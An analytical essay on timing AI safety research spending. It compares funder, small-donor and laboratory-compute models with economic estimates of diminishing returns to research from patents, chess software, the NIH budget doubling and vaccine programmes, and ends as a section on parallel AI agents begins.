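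*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens 2021) presents the model mentioned earlier, in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year. The model covers two centuries, and the funder chooses once a decade how much to spend on safety research. AI's arrival date is uncertain, and so is the total research spending needed to make AI safe. Everyone dies if spending has not reached that total by the time AI arrives. Otherwise, the funder receives a benefit equal to the logarithm of its remaining money.

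Research accumulates linearly in this model, because only the total amount spent counts towards the target. A billion dollars spent in one decade does exactly as much as a hundred million spent in each of ten decades.

The best plan can therefore include long periods with no research. With a median arrival date around 2050, spending peaks at 3% a year. With a median a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. With a median a decade away, the funder spends 5% a year at first, then 1% or 2% if AI still hasn't arrived. Under the power rule with $\eta$ below 1, every decade would include some research.

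Dickens's schedules are gradual for a different reason. The logarithm falls without limit as the remaining money approaches zero, so the funder never spends everything before AI arrives. In the earlier draft, leftover money had no value. When timelines were short and investment returns low, the funder spent a little each decade and then the whole remaining budget at once, usually in or shortly before the decade of greatest risk. When timelines were long or returns high, the funder always kept some money back.

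William Kiely, a reader, objected to the newer version, arguing that surviving should be worth vastly more than any leftover money. Dickens replied that the older version worked as Kiely wanted and also led to faster spending under shorter timelines. He said he had changed it to show that this conclusion holds even when money has other uses. Kiely's objection still matters a great deal for the level of spending, because the 5% ceiling depends on how much the funder values money after AI arrives, not on how research works.

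Dickens also tried the model with labour in place of money. He supposed that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, that recruiting and training expanded it by 20% a year, and that the median arrival date for AI was 2050. The best plan put everyone into recruiting and training until 2050, then assigned about 30% of each decade's labour to research. Because 2050 was the median, the plan left an even chance that AI would arrive before anyone had done any safety research. Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled labour correctly.

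### A small donor in a large field

These models describe someone who controls the whole budget, but most donors control a small part of it. A small donor's gift hardly changes how crowded the field is when other people's spending determines that.

Suppose everyone else spends $X$ in a year and a donor adds $d$. The donor's contribution is

$$(X+d)^{\eta} - X^{\eta} \approx \eta X^{\eta-1}d,$$

which is proportional to $d$ as long as $d$ is much smaller than $X$. The table gives the exact values for $\eta = 0.3$.

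| Gift as a share of others' spending that year | Extra progress | Progress per dollar, compared with the donor's first dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 97% |
| 50% | 12.9% | 86% |
| 100% | 23.1% | 77% |

Even when the field as a whole has steeply diminishing returns, a donor who adds 10% to its funding gets nearly constant returns on the gift. In Cook and Corlouer's full model, additions to the funder's total budget also have nearly constant returns. Starting with 10% more money raises the funder's expected success by 4.7%, and starting with 50% more raises it by 21.8%, slightly less than five times as much.

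The results for constant returns therefore apply to the small donor, who should give everything at the date when a dollar does the most good. That date depends on when other funders spend. In the two-year example, if the others spend 50 in each year, a small gift is worth 25% more in year one, because the field is equally crowded in both years and work in year two may come too late. If the others spend 80 in year one and 20 in year two, the same gift is worth 60% more in year two, despite the risk of missing the deadline.

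If the others already follow the best plan, 61 and 39, a small gift is worth the same in either year. A small donor in a well-run field can give at any time with little loss. The donor has a strong reason to concentrate their giving in particular years only when others are spending too much in some years and too little in others.

This stops being true when the gifts become large enough to correct the imbalance. When others spend 50 in each year, year one remains the better choice until it has received about 28 more. A single donor with a budget of 1 can ignore this limit, but a hundred such donors who all reason the same way will together give year one too much. A donor who is small compared with the field may still be large compared with the project it funds. A million dollars is a tiny part of global safety spending, but it could double the budget of a small research group, and diminishing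 returns within that group would then apply in full.

The argument also assumes that other funders don't react. Suppose one large funder is following the best plan and learns that a small donor will give 1 in year one. The large funder can spend less that year and move the money to other years to restore the balance. The small gift still increases total research, but its timing has no effect. This is one reason Trammell treats the problem as a game.

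### Money that arrives later

Other people may also add money to the field after the donor has decided when to give. Cotton-Barratt's argument for early work depends on this expected growth, with the value of a dollar inversely proportional to the total spent by the deadline.

For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that AI arrives early, when the field will have spent $1 billion in total, and a 70% chance that it arrives late, when the total will be $10 billion. A dollar spent on research now counts in both cases and is worth $0.3/1 + 0.7/10 = 0.37$. A dollar spent after the early date counts only if AI arrives late, and is worth $0.07$. The donor's money would have to grow more than fivefold to justify waiting. If the total were $1 billion in both cases, growth of 43% would be enough.

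In this calculation, a dollar becomes less valuable as others spend more in total before the deadline, whereas under a parallelization penalty it becomes less valuable as they spend more in the same year. If others will spend heavily later, both kinds of diminishing returns favour giving early.

The size of this effect depends on guesses that differ widely. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues estimated that the later problem would receive anywhere from 1.4 to 30 times as much work as the early one. With his median guesses for everything else, the early problem deserves priority if that ratio is above about 3. At the lowest estimate, present work on the early problem is less than half as valuable as work on the later one, and at the highest it is ten times as valuable. The comparison also treats success as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a more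 recent essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons to expect a better future by default if AI takes longer, which would make averting an AI takeover more valuable in that case.

The dispute between Manifund and MacAskill depends on the same question. In Manifund's example, a donor's $1 billion grows tenfold while total philanthropic funding grows to $1 trillion a year. With constant returns, waiting achieves ten times as much as spending now. If progress follows the power rule at $\eta = 0.3$, waiting achieves only about a tenth as much. Manifund itself assumes that impact is proportional to the donor's share of all funding, which falls from 50% to 1%.

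This calculation leaves out the AI workers that MacAskill and Davidson expect to make money spent later much more productive. At $\eta = 0.3$, the same spending would have to produce about ten times as much progress as it does now for waiting to break even. That could happen if AI systems took over most research, but the donor would also need AI to remain safe long enough for the money to help.

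## Calibrated models of a laboratory's compute

A laboratory can't save compute the way a funder saves money, because a chip that sits idle today does no extra work tomorrow. If safety research were the only use for the chips, the laboratory should run all of them on it all the time, even if returns diminished steeply. Spreading the research out makes sense only because the chips have other uses.

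### Three uses for the same chips

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models these uses in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. A laboratory divides its compute among capability research, safety research and running models for paying customers, in shares $c$, $s$ and $i$ that add up to 1. At full speed, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and the laboratory takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months.

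Safety research builds a knowledge stock $S$, which multiplies the catastrophe hazard by $e^{-S}$, so adding 0.69 to the stock halves the hazard at every later stage. A regulator chooses the shares to minimize the total probability of catastrophe, subject to two limits. No stage of AI may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

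The limit on lost services has the same role as the funder's bank balance. Customers can give up only a limited amount of service in total, so the regulator has to decide when giving it up will improve safety the most.

### The learning multiplier

Knowledge grows at the rate $S' = \theta\,y(s)$, where $\theta$ is the productivity of safety research and

$$y(s) = \psi + (1-\psi)\left(\frac{s}{s_0}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \psi = \alpha = \tfrac12, \quad s_0 = 5\%.$$

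Half of the full learning rate needs no dedicated compute, because the laboratory also learns by studying the models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. The exponent here, $\alpha$, plays the same role as the returns exponent $\eta$ and is unrelated to the $\alpha$ that Cook and Corlouer use for the effect of existing knowledge.

| Safety share | Rate of learning, compared with a 5% share |
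|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.21 |
| 20% | 1.50 |
| 55% | 2.16 |
| 100% | 2.74 |

Doubling the share from 5% to 10% raises learning by about a fifth, and giving safety every chip, twenty times the usual share, raises it only 2.74-fold. Half of the learning happens whatever the laboratory does with its compute, so the schedule depends on how the other half responds, which has an exponent of 0.5. Fitting a simple power rule to total learning over the first doubling would give an exponent of 0.27, which is close to Cook's guess of 0.3 for money but wrong for planning a schedule.

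Learning in this formula depends on the share of compute used for safety research, not the amount. A laboratory that keeps this share at 5% has eight times as many chips on it after 18 months, but learns no faster than at the start. This makes early safety compute look better than it would if learning depended on the number of chips.

### Equal value at the margin

If all three uses receive some compute and no limit on the shares gets in the way, the last unit must be worth the same in each:

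$$V(t)\,\frac{\partial F'}{\partial c} \;=\; A(t)\,\theta\,y'(s) \;=\; \nu\,\frac{\partial b}{\partial i}.$$

The first term is the value of extra capability research. $F'$ is the pace of progress, and $V$ is the value of a gain in capability, which brings customers better models sooner but also adds danger. The middle term is the value of extra safety research. $A(t)$ is the total catastrophe hazard still to come. One more unit of knowledge reduces all of that hazard by the same proportion, so knowledge is worth more when more hazard remains.

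The last term is what customers lose. The services they receive at each moment have a value $b$, proportional to the square root of the compute they use multiplied by the quality of the models. The price $\nu$ converts lost services into catastrophe hazard. It is the same at every date because a single limit covers the losses at all dates.

When all three uses have square-root returns, each one's best share is proportional to the square of its value coefficient. In Gan's example, coefficients in the ratio 2:1:1 give shares of four-sixths, one-sixth and one-sixth. The two-year budget with square-root progress followed the same rule.

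### Why safety compute comes early

The condition for safety and customers determines how the ratio between their shares changes over time:

$$\frac{s}{i} \;\propto\; \left[\frac{A(t)}{e^{0.055\,t}\,\sqrt{q(t)}}\right]^{2}.$$

Time is in months, and $q$ is the quality of the models, which rises tenfold by the end. The numerator falls as the laboratory gets past some of the danger, because less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. The denominator rises because each percentage point of compute contains more chips and runs better models, so customers lose more by giving it up. The 0.055 is the monthly rate at which extra chips raise the value of a customer's share, about 5.8%, less 0.25% for discounting.

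By Gan's Proposition 4, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute in the baseline falls by at least 10.46% a month while both shares are free to move. That minimum includes only the growth of compute, and the other two effects make the ratio fall faster. Even at the minimum rate, the ratio would drop to about 27% of its starting value in a year.

Diminishing returns slow this shift but don't cause it. If safety learning and customer value both had an exponent of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the minimum fall would be 64% a month. With exponents of 0.25, it would be 3.5%.

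The ratio would rise instead if the productivity of safety research grew fast enough as AI advanced. It would have to grow by more than 5.5% a month just to offset the growth of compute. If productivity rises exponentially with capability, it has to increase more than 3.16-fold over the whole period for a reversal to be possible, so a threefold rise, which Gan also considers, can't reverse the fall at any date. A threefold rise might be enough if half of the existing knowledge also became useless as models grew stronger, since later safety research would then keep more of its value.

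Other assumptions affect how fast the ratio falls:

- If the learning that uses compute grew with the square root of the number of chips, compute growth would raise the value of safety and customer compute equally. The 10.46% minimum would disappear, though the ratio would usually still fall for the other two reasons.
- If danger continued after the final stage, $A$ would not shrink to zero. In the baseline this slows the fall without reversing it.
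- The regulator gives a unit of lost services the same weight at every date. In economic models where richer people care less about extra consumption, growth makes safety relatively more valuable over time.

### What front-loading gains

Gan searched numerically for good schedules of several kinds. In all the schedules below, capability research keeps its 50% share, so AI arrives on time. All but the first reach the limit on lost services.

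| Safety share over the 18 months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for about 12 months, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Six levels | 51.1% |
| Twelve levels, from over a third down to 5% | 51.0% |

Front-loading therefore reduces the probability of catastrophe by up to 6.7 percentage points without making customers any worse off. In the twelve-level schedule, safety research falls to its minimum share of 5% when AI is halfway to its final capability. This happens in about month 15, because the second half of the increase in capability takes only three months at full speed.

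A single change of level achieves five-sixths of the gain. A laboratory that can revise its plan only once does about one percentage point worse than one that can revise it eleven times, so the regulator has little to gain from a schedule with many steps. These are the best schedules the search found, and Gan doesn't claim they are exactly optimal.

Allowing cuts to capability research would reduce the risk by at most another 0.91 points. Such cuts matter more when the regulator is willing to sacrifice more services. With a limit of 69.1% instead of 11.5%, customers have so little compute left that taking more from them would greatly reduce services. Cutting capability research then lowers the risk by a further 9 to 16 points, depending on how much of the freed compute customers can use once the final stage is complete.

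### Smoothing caused by a competing use

A gradual schedule in this model does not require diminishing returns to safety research. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, so that each extra percentage point of safety compute adds the same amount of knowledge, and capability research keeps its half of the chips. The condition for dividing the other half becomes

$$\frac{A(t)\,\theta\,(1-\psi)}{s_0} \;=\; \frac{\nu\,e^{0.055\,t}\sqrt{q(t)}}{2\sqrt{i}}.$$

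The left side no longer depends on the safety share, but the right side still depends on the customers' share. The laboratory moves compute from customers to safety until the next unit would be worth as much to customers as to safety.

For example, let customers' services be worth $\sqrt{i}$ and let safety compute be worth $v$ per unit of share.

| Value of safety compute, $v$ | Customers' share | Safety share |
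|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 16% | 34% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 39% | 11% |
| 0.71 or less | 50% | 0% |

When the value of safety compute falls from 1 to 0.8, its share falls by more than half, but not to zero. In Gan's scenario, the value of safety compute falls steadily relative to that of customer compute. With $\alpha = 1$, the customers' share would therefore grow by at least 11.7% a month, and safety research would shrink gradually until it reached its minimum.

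If customers' services also had constant returns, the change would no longer be gradual, because all the compute in this half would go to whichever use was worth more at the time. The remaining hazard only falls and customer compute only becomes more valuable, so the laboratory would switch once, from safety to customers. Under the same 11.5% limit, customers would get no compute for a little over nine months and then get all of it back.

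So a laboratory that winds down its safety research gradually may still believe that twice the safety compute produces twice the results, because its customers' diminishing returns are enough to explain the schedule. Leftover money had the same effect in Dickens's model.

### Putting all compute into safety first

The learn-then-replay plan begins by putting all compute into safety research for up to 12 months, which looks like the opposite of these schedules. This phase resembles the corner solution of a linear problem, but learning still follows the same square-root rule.

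In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan sets the ceiling on the catastrophe hazard at about 4.9% a month for three companies together, and the limit on delay at 12 months. The regulator has to promise both without knowing how productive safety research is. Gan calls the limit on delay a deadline, but it is unrelated to the uncertain date of AI's arrival.

Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the most advanced model would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so the laboratory needs a knowledge stock of at least $\ln 57$, or 4.05. In Gan's baseline, $\theta$ is 0.086 a month. With every chip on safety research, the stock grows by 0.236 a month and reaches 4.05 in 17.2 months. The laboratory has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay, so it cannot keep both promises if $\theta$ is below 57% of its baseline value.

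Under learn-then-replay, the laboratory can keep both promises if productivity $\theta$ is at least 69% of the baseline. After a year of pure safety research, it continues to give safety all the compute that capability research doesn't need, and customers get nothing until month 30. At 69%, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of their services over five years.

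Raising the safety share from 55% to 100% increases the learning multiplier only from 2.16 to 2.74, so a planner who cared about customers would hesitate to give safety the last 45%. Gan does so because the plan is meant to keep both promises, not to be the best schedule, and any extra knowledge helps keep them.

When Gan looks for the plan of this type that reduces services to customers the least, the all-safety phase gets shorter. At the baseline productivity it lasts 7.5 months, after which capability research gets 21% of the compute, safety 40% and customers 39%. This plan reduces services over five years by 4.1%, compared with at least 5.0% for plans that start with a full year of safety research.

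The same paper contains another all-or-nothing result, this one about pauses. Suppose the laboratory pauses capability research, moves that compute to safety, and afterwards resumes development at the original pace. If only the probability of catastrophe matters, the best choice is either not to pause or to pause for the full 12 months. The safety share stays fixed during the pause, so each month adds the same amount of knowledge. If that knowledge keeps its value, each month reduces the later danger and the danger of waiting by the same proportion. So if the first month is worthwhile, the next one is too. The square root gives diminishing returns to using more chips within a month, not to adding months.

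A 12-month pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Starting the pause later doesn't help in the baseline, or if the productivity of safety research triples as AI advances. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless by the end, the best starting date moves to month 9. A pause starting then reduces the probability by 48 points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause.

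### How much depends on assumed curves

Gan also considers whether customers or capability research should give up the extra compute for safety. Slowing capability research gives all safety learning more time, including the half that needs no dedicated compute. It also delays the date when AI reaches its final stage and customers can use the compute that had gone to capability research. It is better to take the compute from customers if their share after that date would be above a certain threshold. In Gan's main case they would get 95%.

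The last column below gives this threshold for different values of $\psi$ and $\alpha$. The columns before it apply the learning formula.

| $\psi$ | $\alpha$ | Learning if the safety share doubles | Learning with all compute | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.21 | 2.74 | 63.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.87 | 75.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.07 | 1.41 | 95.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.35 | 116.0% |

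The case for slowing AI down instead is stronger when extra compute adds less knowledge. At $\alpha = 0.2$, taking compute from capability research loses about as much as taking it from customers, and at $\psi = 0.9$ it loses less, however much compute customers can use later. The results depend even more on the curve for customers. Replacing the square root with an exponent of 0.25 raises the threshold to 240%, and an exponent of 0.75 lowers it to 43%.

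The choice of $\alpha$ also affects whether the regulator can keep both promises. With the same ceiling and hazards, $\alpha = 0.2$ would raise the minimum productivity from 57% to 111% of the baseline, so no plan could keep them at the baseline productivity. With $\alpha = 1$, putting all compute into safety would speed up learning 10.5-fold, and the minimum would fall to 15%.

These curves are not based on measurements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on competing laboratories, lists both $\psi$ and $\alpha$ as assumed. Estimating $\alpha$ would require evidence of how much more safety research a laboratory completes when it uses more compute at once.

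The risk figures are judgments by one forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In its worked example, AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and strict regulation reduces this to about 40%. Gan treats the regulation as a 12-month pause and chooses the value of $\theta$ that gives the 40% risk. If the group had put the risk under regulation at 50%, the fitted productivity would be about 30% lower, and front-loaded safety research would leave a 58% risk instead of 51%.

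Gan repeats the comparison with a range of other risk figures. If the risk at full speed is 25%, constant safety research reduces it to 16.3% and front-loaded research to 13.8%. Front-loading does better in every version, by 0.5 to 8.5 percentage points. All versions keep $\alpha$ at 0.5, so they test the risk judgments but not the assumption about diminishing returns.

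## Statistical estimates and funding surges

Gan assumed a returns exponent of 0.5, and Cook guessed 0.3. Economists have spent decades estimating the same quantity for research in general, because theories of economic growth depend on it.

### One growth rate, many explanations

Their usual starting point is the idea production function, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$A' = \theta L^{\lambda}A^{\varphi}.$$

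$A$ is the stock of ideas, $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\theta$ is a constant. Cook and Corlouer's equation for research has the same form, except that it includes a term for decay and uses $\eta$ in place of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ in place of $\varphi$, the effect of existing ideas. When $\lambda$ is below 1, economists say that researchers are stepping on one another's toes.

The trouble comes when ideas and researchers both grow at steady rates, $g_A$ and $g_L$. Dividing the equation by $A$ gives the growth rate of ideas, $\theta L^{\lambda}A^{\varphi-1}$. This stays constant only if the growth in researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of adding another 1% to the stock, which requires

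$$\frac{g_A}{g_L} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\varphi}.$$

The two growth rates therefore give one equation for two unknowns. Either a low $\lambda$ or a low $\varphi$ makes progress slow relative to the growth in researchers.

A wide range of explanations fits the US data. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that between 1948 and 2014 research inputs grew by 5.15% a year, while total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital don't account for, grew by 1.41%. The ratio of productivity growth to input growth is 0.27. Each row of the table, calculated from those figures, fits this ratio equally well. The last three columns show what would happen, compared with the original trend, if the number of researchers doubled permanently.

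| $\lambda$ | $\varphi$ | Extra progress at first | Extra ideas in the long run | Years to reach half the long-run gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | 100% | 21% | 11 |
| 0.5 | −0.83 | 41% | 21% | 25 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 15% | 21% | 69 |

In the first row, researchers never get in one another's way, but discoveries quickly become harder. In the last row, existing ideas help researchers find new ones, but doubling the number of researchers barely speeds up progress. The eventual gain is the same in both rows, so a government planning for the next century could ignore the difference. It matters to a safety funder because the deadline may come long before that gain arrives.

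The same ambiguity affects evidence that research is becoming less productive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If $\lambda = 1$, each doubling had become 18 times as hard. If $\lambda = 0.3$, 18 times as many researchers get only 2.4 times as much done in a year, so each doubling had become 2.4 times as hard.

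Real growth is never perfectly steady, so in principle a statistician could use the fluctuations to separate the two exponents. Erdil and colleagues tried this with the US data and found that the fluctuations were too small. Productivity and research inputs had a correlation of 0.974, which reduced 67 years of data to the equivalent of about three independent observations. Their best estimate of $\lambda$ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. A conventional 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to 2.9, which includes increasing returns, constant returns, steeply diminishing returns, and the possibility that extra researchers made no difference.

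### Estimates from chess, patents and AI

Erdil and colleagues got a much more precise estimate of $\lambda$ from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers, and the number of tests varied a good deal between 2013 and 2024. The researchers compared this number with 255 measurements of the program's efficiency, meaning how little computing it needs to play at a given strength. Their estimate was 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, so doubling the number of tests raises progress by about 31%.

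This result is clearly below 1, if their model is right. But it describes the effect of running more tests, not of adding more developers. Doubling the tests would give disappointing results without twice as many good ideas to try. Cause and effect might also be mixed up, because developers may run more tests when they have something promising, and Erdil and colleagues had no way to correct for this.

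They also looked at four other areas of software research: computer vision, reinforcement learning, logic solvers and linear programming. For each they had only an average rate of improvement over a decade or so and a count of authors, so they combined these with very loose initial assumptions about the exponents. Their 90% interval for $\lambda$ in computer vision runs from 0.3 to 6.0, and the others are about as wide or wider, so a funder can't learn anything useful about $\lambda$ from these results.

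Many older studies compare research spending with patents, often across firms. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects some of their estimates of the exponent on research inputs:

| Study | Estimates | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
| Kortum (1993) | 0.12 to 0.30 | Patent equation |
| Hall and others (1988) | 0.16 to 0.34 | Patent equation |
| Hall and others (1988) | 0.23 to 0.32 | Patent equation with firm effects |
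| Pakes and Griliches (1984) | 0.56 | Patents and earlier research spending |

Including firm effects roughly means comparing a firm's patents in years when it spent more with those in years when it spent less. This controls for lasting differences between firms, and it hardly changes the estimates.

Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled a wider set of such estimates in a meta-analysis, which Erdil and colleagues cite as evidence of fairly strong diminishing returns. The average exponent is around 0.2, so doubling research inputs raises yearly output by about 15%. Estimates tend to be higher when the input is labour, and there are some signs of publication bias.

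An exponent of 0.2 may be too low. Errors in measuring research inputs usually pull an estimate like this towards zero. Patents also come from several years of earlier work, so comparing them with one year's spending misses part of the effect. This may be why Pakes and Griliches, who allowed for earlier spending, got the highest figure in the table. The estimate could also be too high, because studies of separate firms can miss the loss when two firms duplicate each other's work. On balance, $\lambda$ seems likely to be below 1 in most established fields, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact average.

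The newest estimate, for AI research itself, comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems that help with AI research could keep accelerating progress on their own. They assume that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples, which gives a combined return, $\lambda/(1-\varphi)$, of 1. That fits constant returns ($\lambda = 1$) with $\varphi = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.3$ with $\varphi = 0.7$ equally well. The combined return is also uncertain, since one estimate they cite has algorithms improving tenfold each year, which would raise it to about 2.1.

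Cunningham and colleagues can use the combined return because they are asking about sustained growth. Modellers who need $\lambda$ by itself generally choose a value for it. *GATE* chooses one for software, then sets the other exponent so that the combined return matches an estimate of 1.25. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that $\lambda$ is 0.75.

AI companies could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The aim is to learn how well researchers and compute can replace each other, but the answer about doubling both would also give a rough value for $\lambda$. If managers expected 60% more progress from doubling both, $\lambda$ would be about 0.68.

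### The doubling of the NIH budget

A sudden surge in funding can be more informative than decades of steady growth. Effort changes within a few years, while the stock of ideas changes little in that time, so discoveries becoming harder can't explain most of any shortfall in output.

The US government ran something close to this experiment between 1998 and 2003, when it doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) examined the results in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* The table uses their figures.

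| Measure | Change during the doubling |
|---|---|
| Annual budget | From about $14 billion to $27 billion |
| Budget after general inflation | +76% |
| Budget after inflation in biomedical research costs | +66% |
| Main research grants awarded per year | +19% |
| Postdoctoral researchers in biology | +18% |
| Senior faculty in the life sciences | +13% |

If research had constant returns to money, a 66% increase in real spending should eventually have produced 66% more research each year. With an exponent of 0.3, it would have produced 16% more.

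Freeman and Van Reenen had trouble finding clear evidence of any increase. The number of biomedical papers from US laboratories grew steadily after 1999, with no obvious jump. Biology and medicine's share of American scientific papers did not grow either, although their share of basic research funding did.

They also cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren, which compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one. Winning a grant only slightly increased how much a scientist published, though it made more difference for younger scientists. A bigger budget pays for more of these borderline applications, so the result suggests that extra grants led to little additional research. But some unsuccessful applicants may have found money elsewhere, in which case the comparison understates a grant's effect.

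Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and that counting papers ignores their quality. A 10% gain in papers by 2003 would imply an exponent of 0.19 and would have added only about 2% a year to the growth in papers, which would be easy to miss. A 40% gain would imply an exponent of 0.66 and would have added about 7% a year, which would be harder to miss. The publication record is therefore better evidence against constant returns than for any particular exponent below 1.

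Here too, the estimate depends on whether the input is money or people. The same 10% gain gives an exponent of 0.68 when measured against roughly 15% more people instead of 66% more money. Much of the new money evidently raised spending per researcher, so the lower exponent for money is not evidence that researchers obstruct one another.

Some of the losses probably came from the speed of the increase. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a simple model in which a fixed share of scientists leaves each year and newly trained ones replace them. Suppose a field has 100 scientists and 5% leave each year, so it needs five recruits a year to stay the same size. To grow to 150 scientists within five years, it has to recruit 15 to 17 a year. Once it reaches 150, it needs only seven or eight. The field has to build training capacity that it will soon stop using, and many of the people it trains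 won't find permanent positions.

The NIH went through a harsher version of this. Its budget lost about 11% of its real value between 2003 and 2007. Experienced researchers succeeded with 35% of their applications in 2003 but 24% in 2006. Among first-time winners, the share who succeeded with their original proposal fell from 61% in 1998 to 28% in 2007, so many more of them spent time revising and resubmitting.

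The funding cuts came too soon to show whether the field had grown too fast or was too large. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend gradual increases because they think growing twice as fast costs more than twice as much. Their evidence supports that advice, but it doesn't separate the temporary effects of fast growth from a lasting penalty for having more people work in parallel.

### Higher pay instead of more research

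A surge in funding can also push up researchers' pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Goolsbee notes that most research spending goes to salaries and that the supply of scientists responds slowly to pay. Using US survey data on wages, he found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly.

*rerouting the pork barrel*, a column about his findings, compares two groups of engineers. Pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence, but did not rise in the same way for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers. A general boom in engineering would have raised pay in both groups, so the difference makes government spending a more likely cause.

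Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well research funding works may be 30 to 50% too high because some of the money goes to higher wages. If so, a quarter to a third of the apparent effect was higher pay. This loss is large, but smaller than the one *GATE* assumes when it converts money into labour.

During the NIH doubling, rising research costs seem to have absorbed relatively little of the added money. Biomedical research prices rose only about 6% more than consumer prices over the five years, which accounts for the difference between the 76% and 66% increases in the table. One possible reason is that American laboratories could recruit from abroad, and foreign-born researchers made up much of the increase in postdocs.

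AI safety might have a similar advantage, since it is small and can recruit from the much larger field of machine learning. Doubling the number of safety researchers hardly changes total demand for people who can train AI models. But a funder may still have to compete with AI companies for these people, and in any one year few people have years of experience in safety research.

### When a crash programme pays

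Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, is an example of expensive parallel work succeeding. To avoid delay, the government backed several vaccines at once and paid for manufacturing before trials had shown which ones worked, accepting that some of the spending would be wasted. Moderna's vaccine, which the programme funded, was in use by the end of the year. Some of the others never received authorisation in the United States.

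The programme could have been worth its cost even if research had steeply diminishing returns, so this doesn't show that returns are nearly constant. Suppose each vaccine has an even chance of working, independently of the others. Funding one vaccine gives a 50% chance of success, and funding six gives a 98% chance that at least one works. Spending six times as much therefore does not quite double the chance of success, which corresponds to an exponent of only 0.38. The extra spending makes sense because a failed first attempt would have meant months of additional deaths.

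Vaccine developers also had advantages that safety researchers may lack. They could build on many years of earlier research and use large trials to find out within months whether a vaccine worked. As with Nelson's aircraft prototypes, parallel work is most useful when researchers can reliably test which approaches work best.

### Applying the estimates to a young field

All these estimates come from fields that differ from AI safety in important ways. Biomedical research was already enormous in 1998. Duplication is probably rarer in a small field, so a young field could have a higher exponent than the NIH record suggests. But the NIH could place new researchers in thousands of established laboratories, whereas a young field has few people who can supervise newcomers. If a young field's budget doubled overnight, its exponent for the first year could be even lower than that of biomedicine.

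A young field is also especially hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues point out that when a field is new, a narrow count of researchers can grow much faster than a broad one. Suppose useful safety knowledge grows by 15% a year, self-described safety researchers by 30%, and all researchers whose work contributes to safety by 10%. The combined return is 0.5 with the narrow count and 1.5 with the broad one. Funding also tends to rise when a field looks promising, which can make money appear more productive than it is.

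The evidence gives moderate support to diminishing returns within a year but very little support to any specific exponent. The rule for spending a fixed share of the remaining money isn't very sensitive to which exponent is used, though. The table applies this rule with savings earning 5% a year, treating each exponent as if it applied to money.

| Exponent | Source | Spending rate if the arrival hazard is 10% | Spending rate if it is 4% |
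|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Average in the meta-analysis | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| 0.39 | Stockfish | 13.2% | 3.4% |
| 0.56 | Highest of the patent estimates | 16.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | Assumption in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 25.0% | 1.0% |

At a hazard of 10%, using the Stockfish estimate instead of the lowest one raises spending by only two percentage points. A funder who plans for an exponent of 0.2 when the truth is 0.56, or the reverse, loses less than 2% of the research it could have achieved. If the true exponent is 0.75, planning for 0.2 loses about 6%.

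Changing the hazard from 10% to 4% has a much larger effect than choosing a different estimate, except for the US productivity estimate of 1.33. Taken literally, that estimate would mean increasing returns and a plan that concentrates spending in a short burst, but its margin of error is far too wide to justify such a plan.

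## Trials and records of AI agents working in parallel

Experiments with AI agents can test returns to parallel work more directly than national statistics can. An agent is a language model that uses tools and works through a task by itself. Nobody can rerun the NIH doubling with a smaller increase to see what would have changed, but an experimenter can set identical copies of an agent to work on the same problem, all at once or one after another. The results also bear directly on safety research, because agents may do a growing share of it.

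### Repeated attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use more agents is to give them all the same problem and hope that one solves it. If each succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ agents succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

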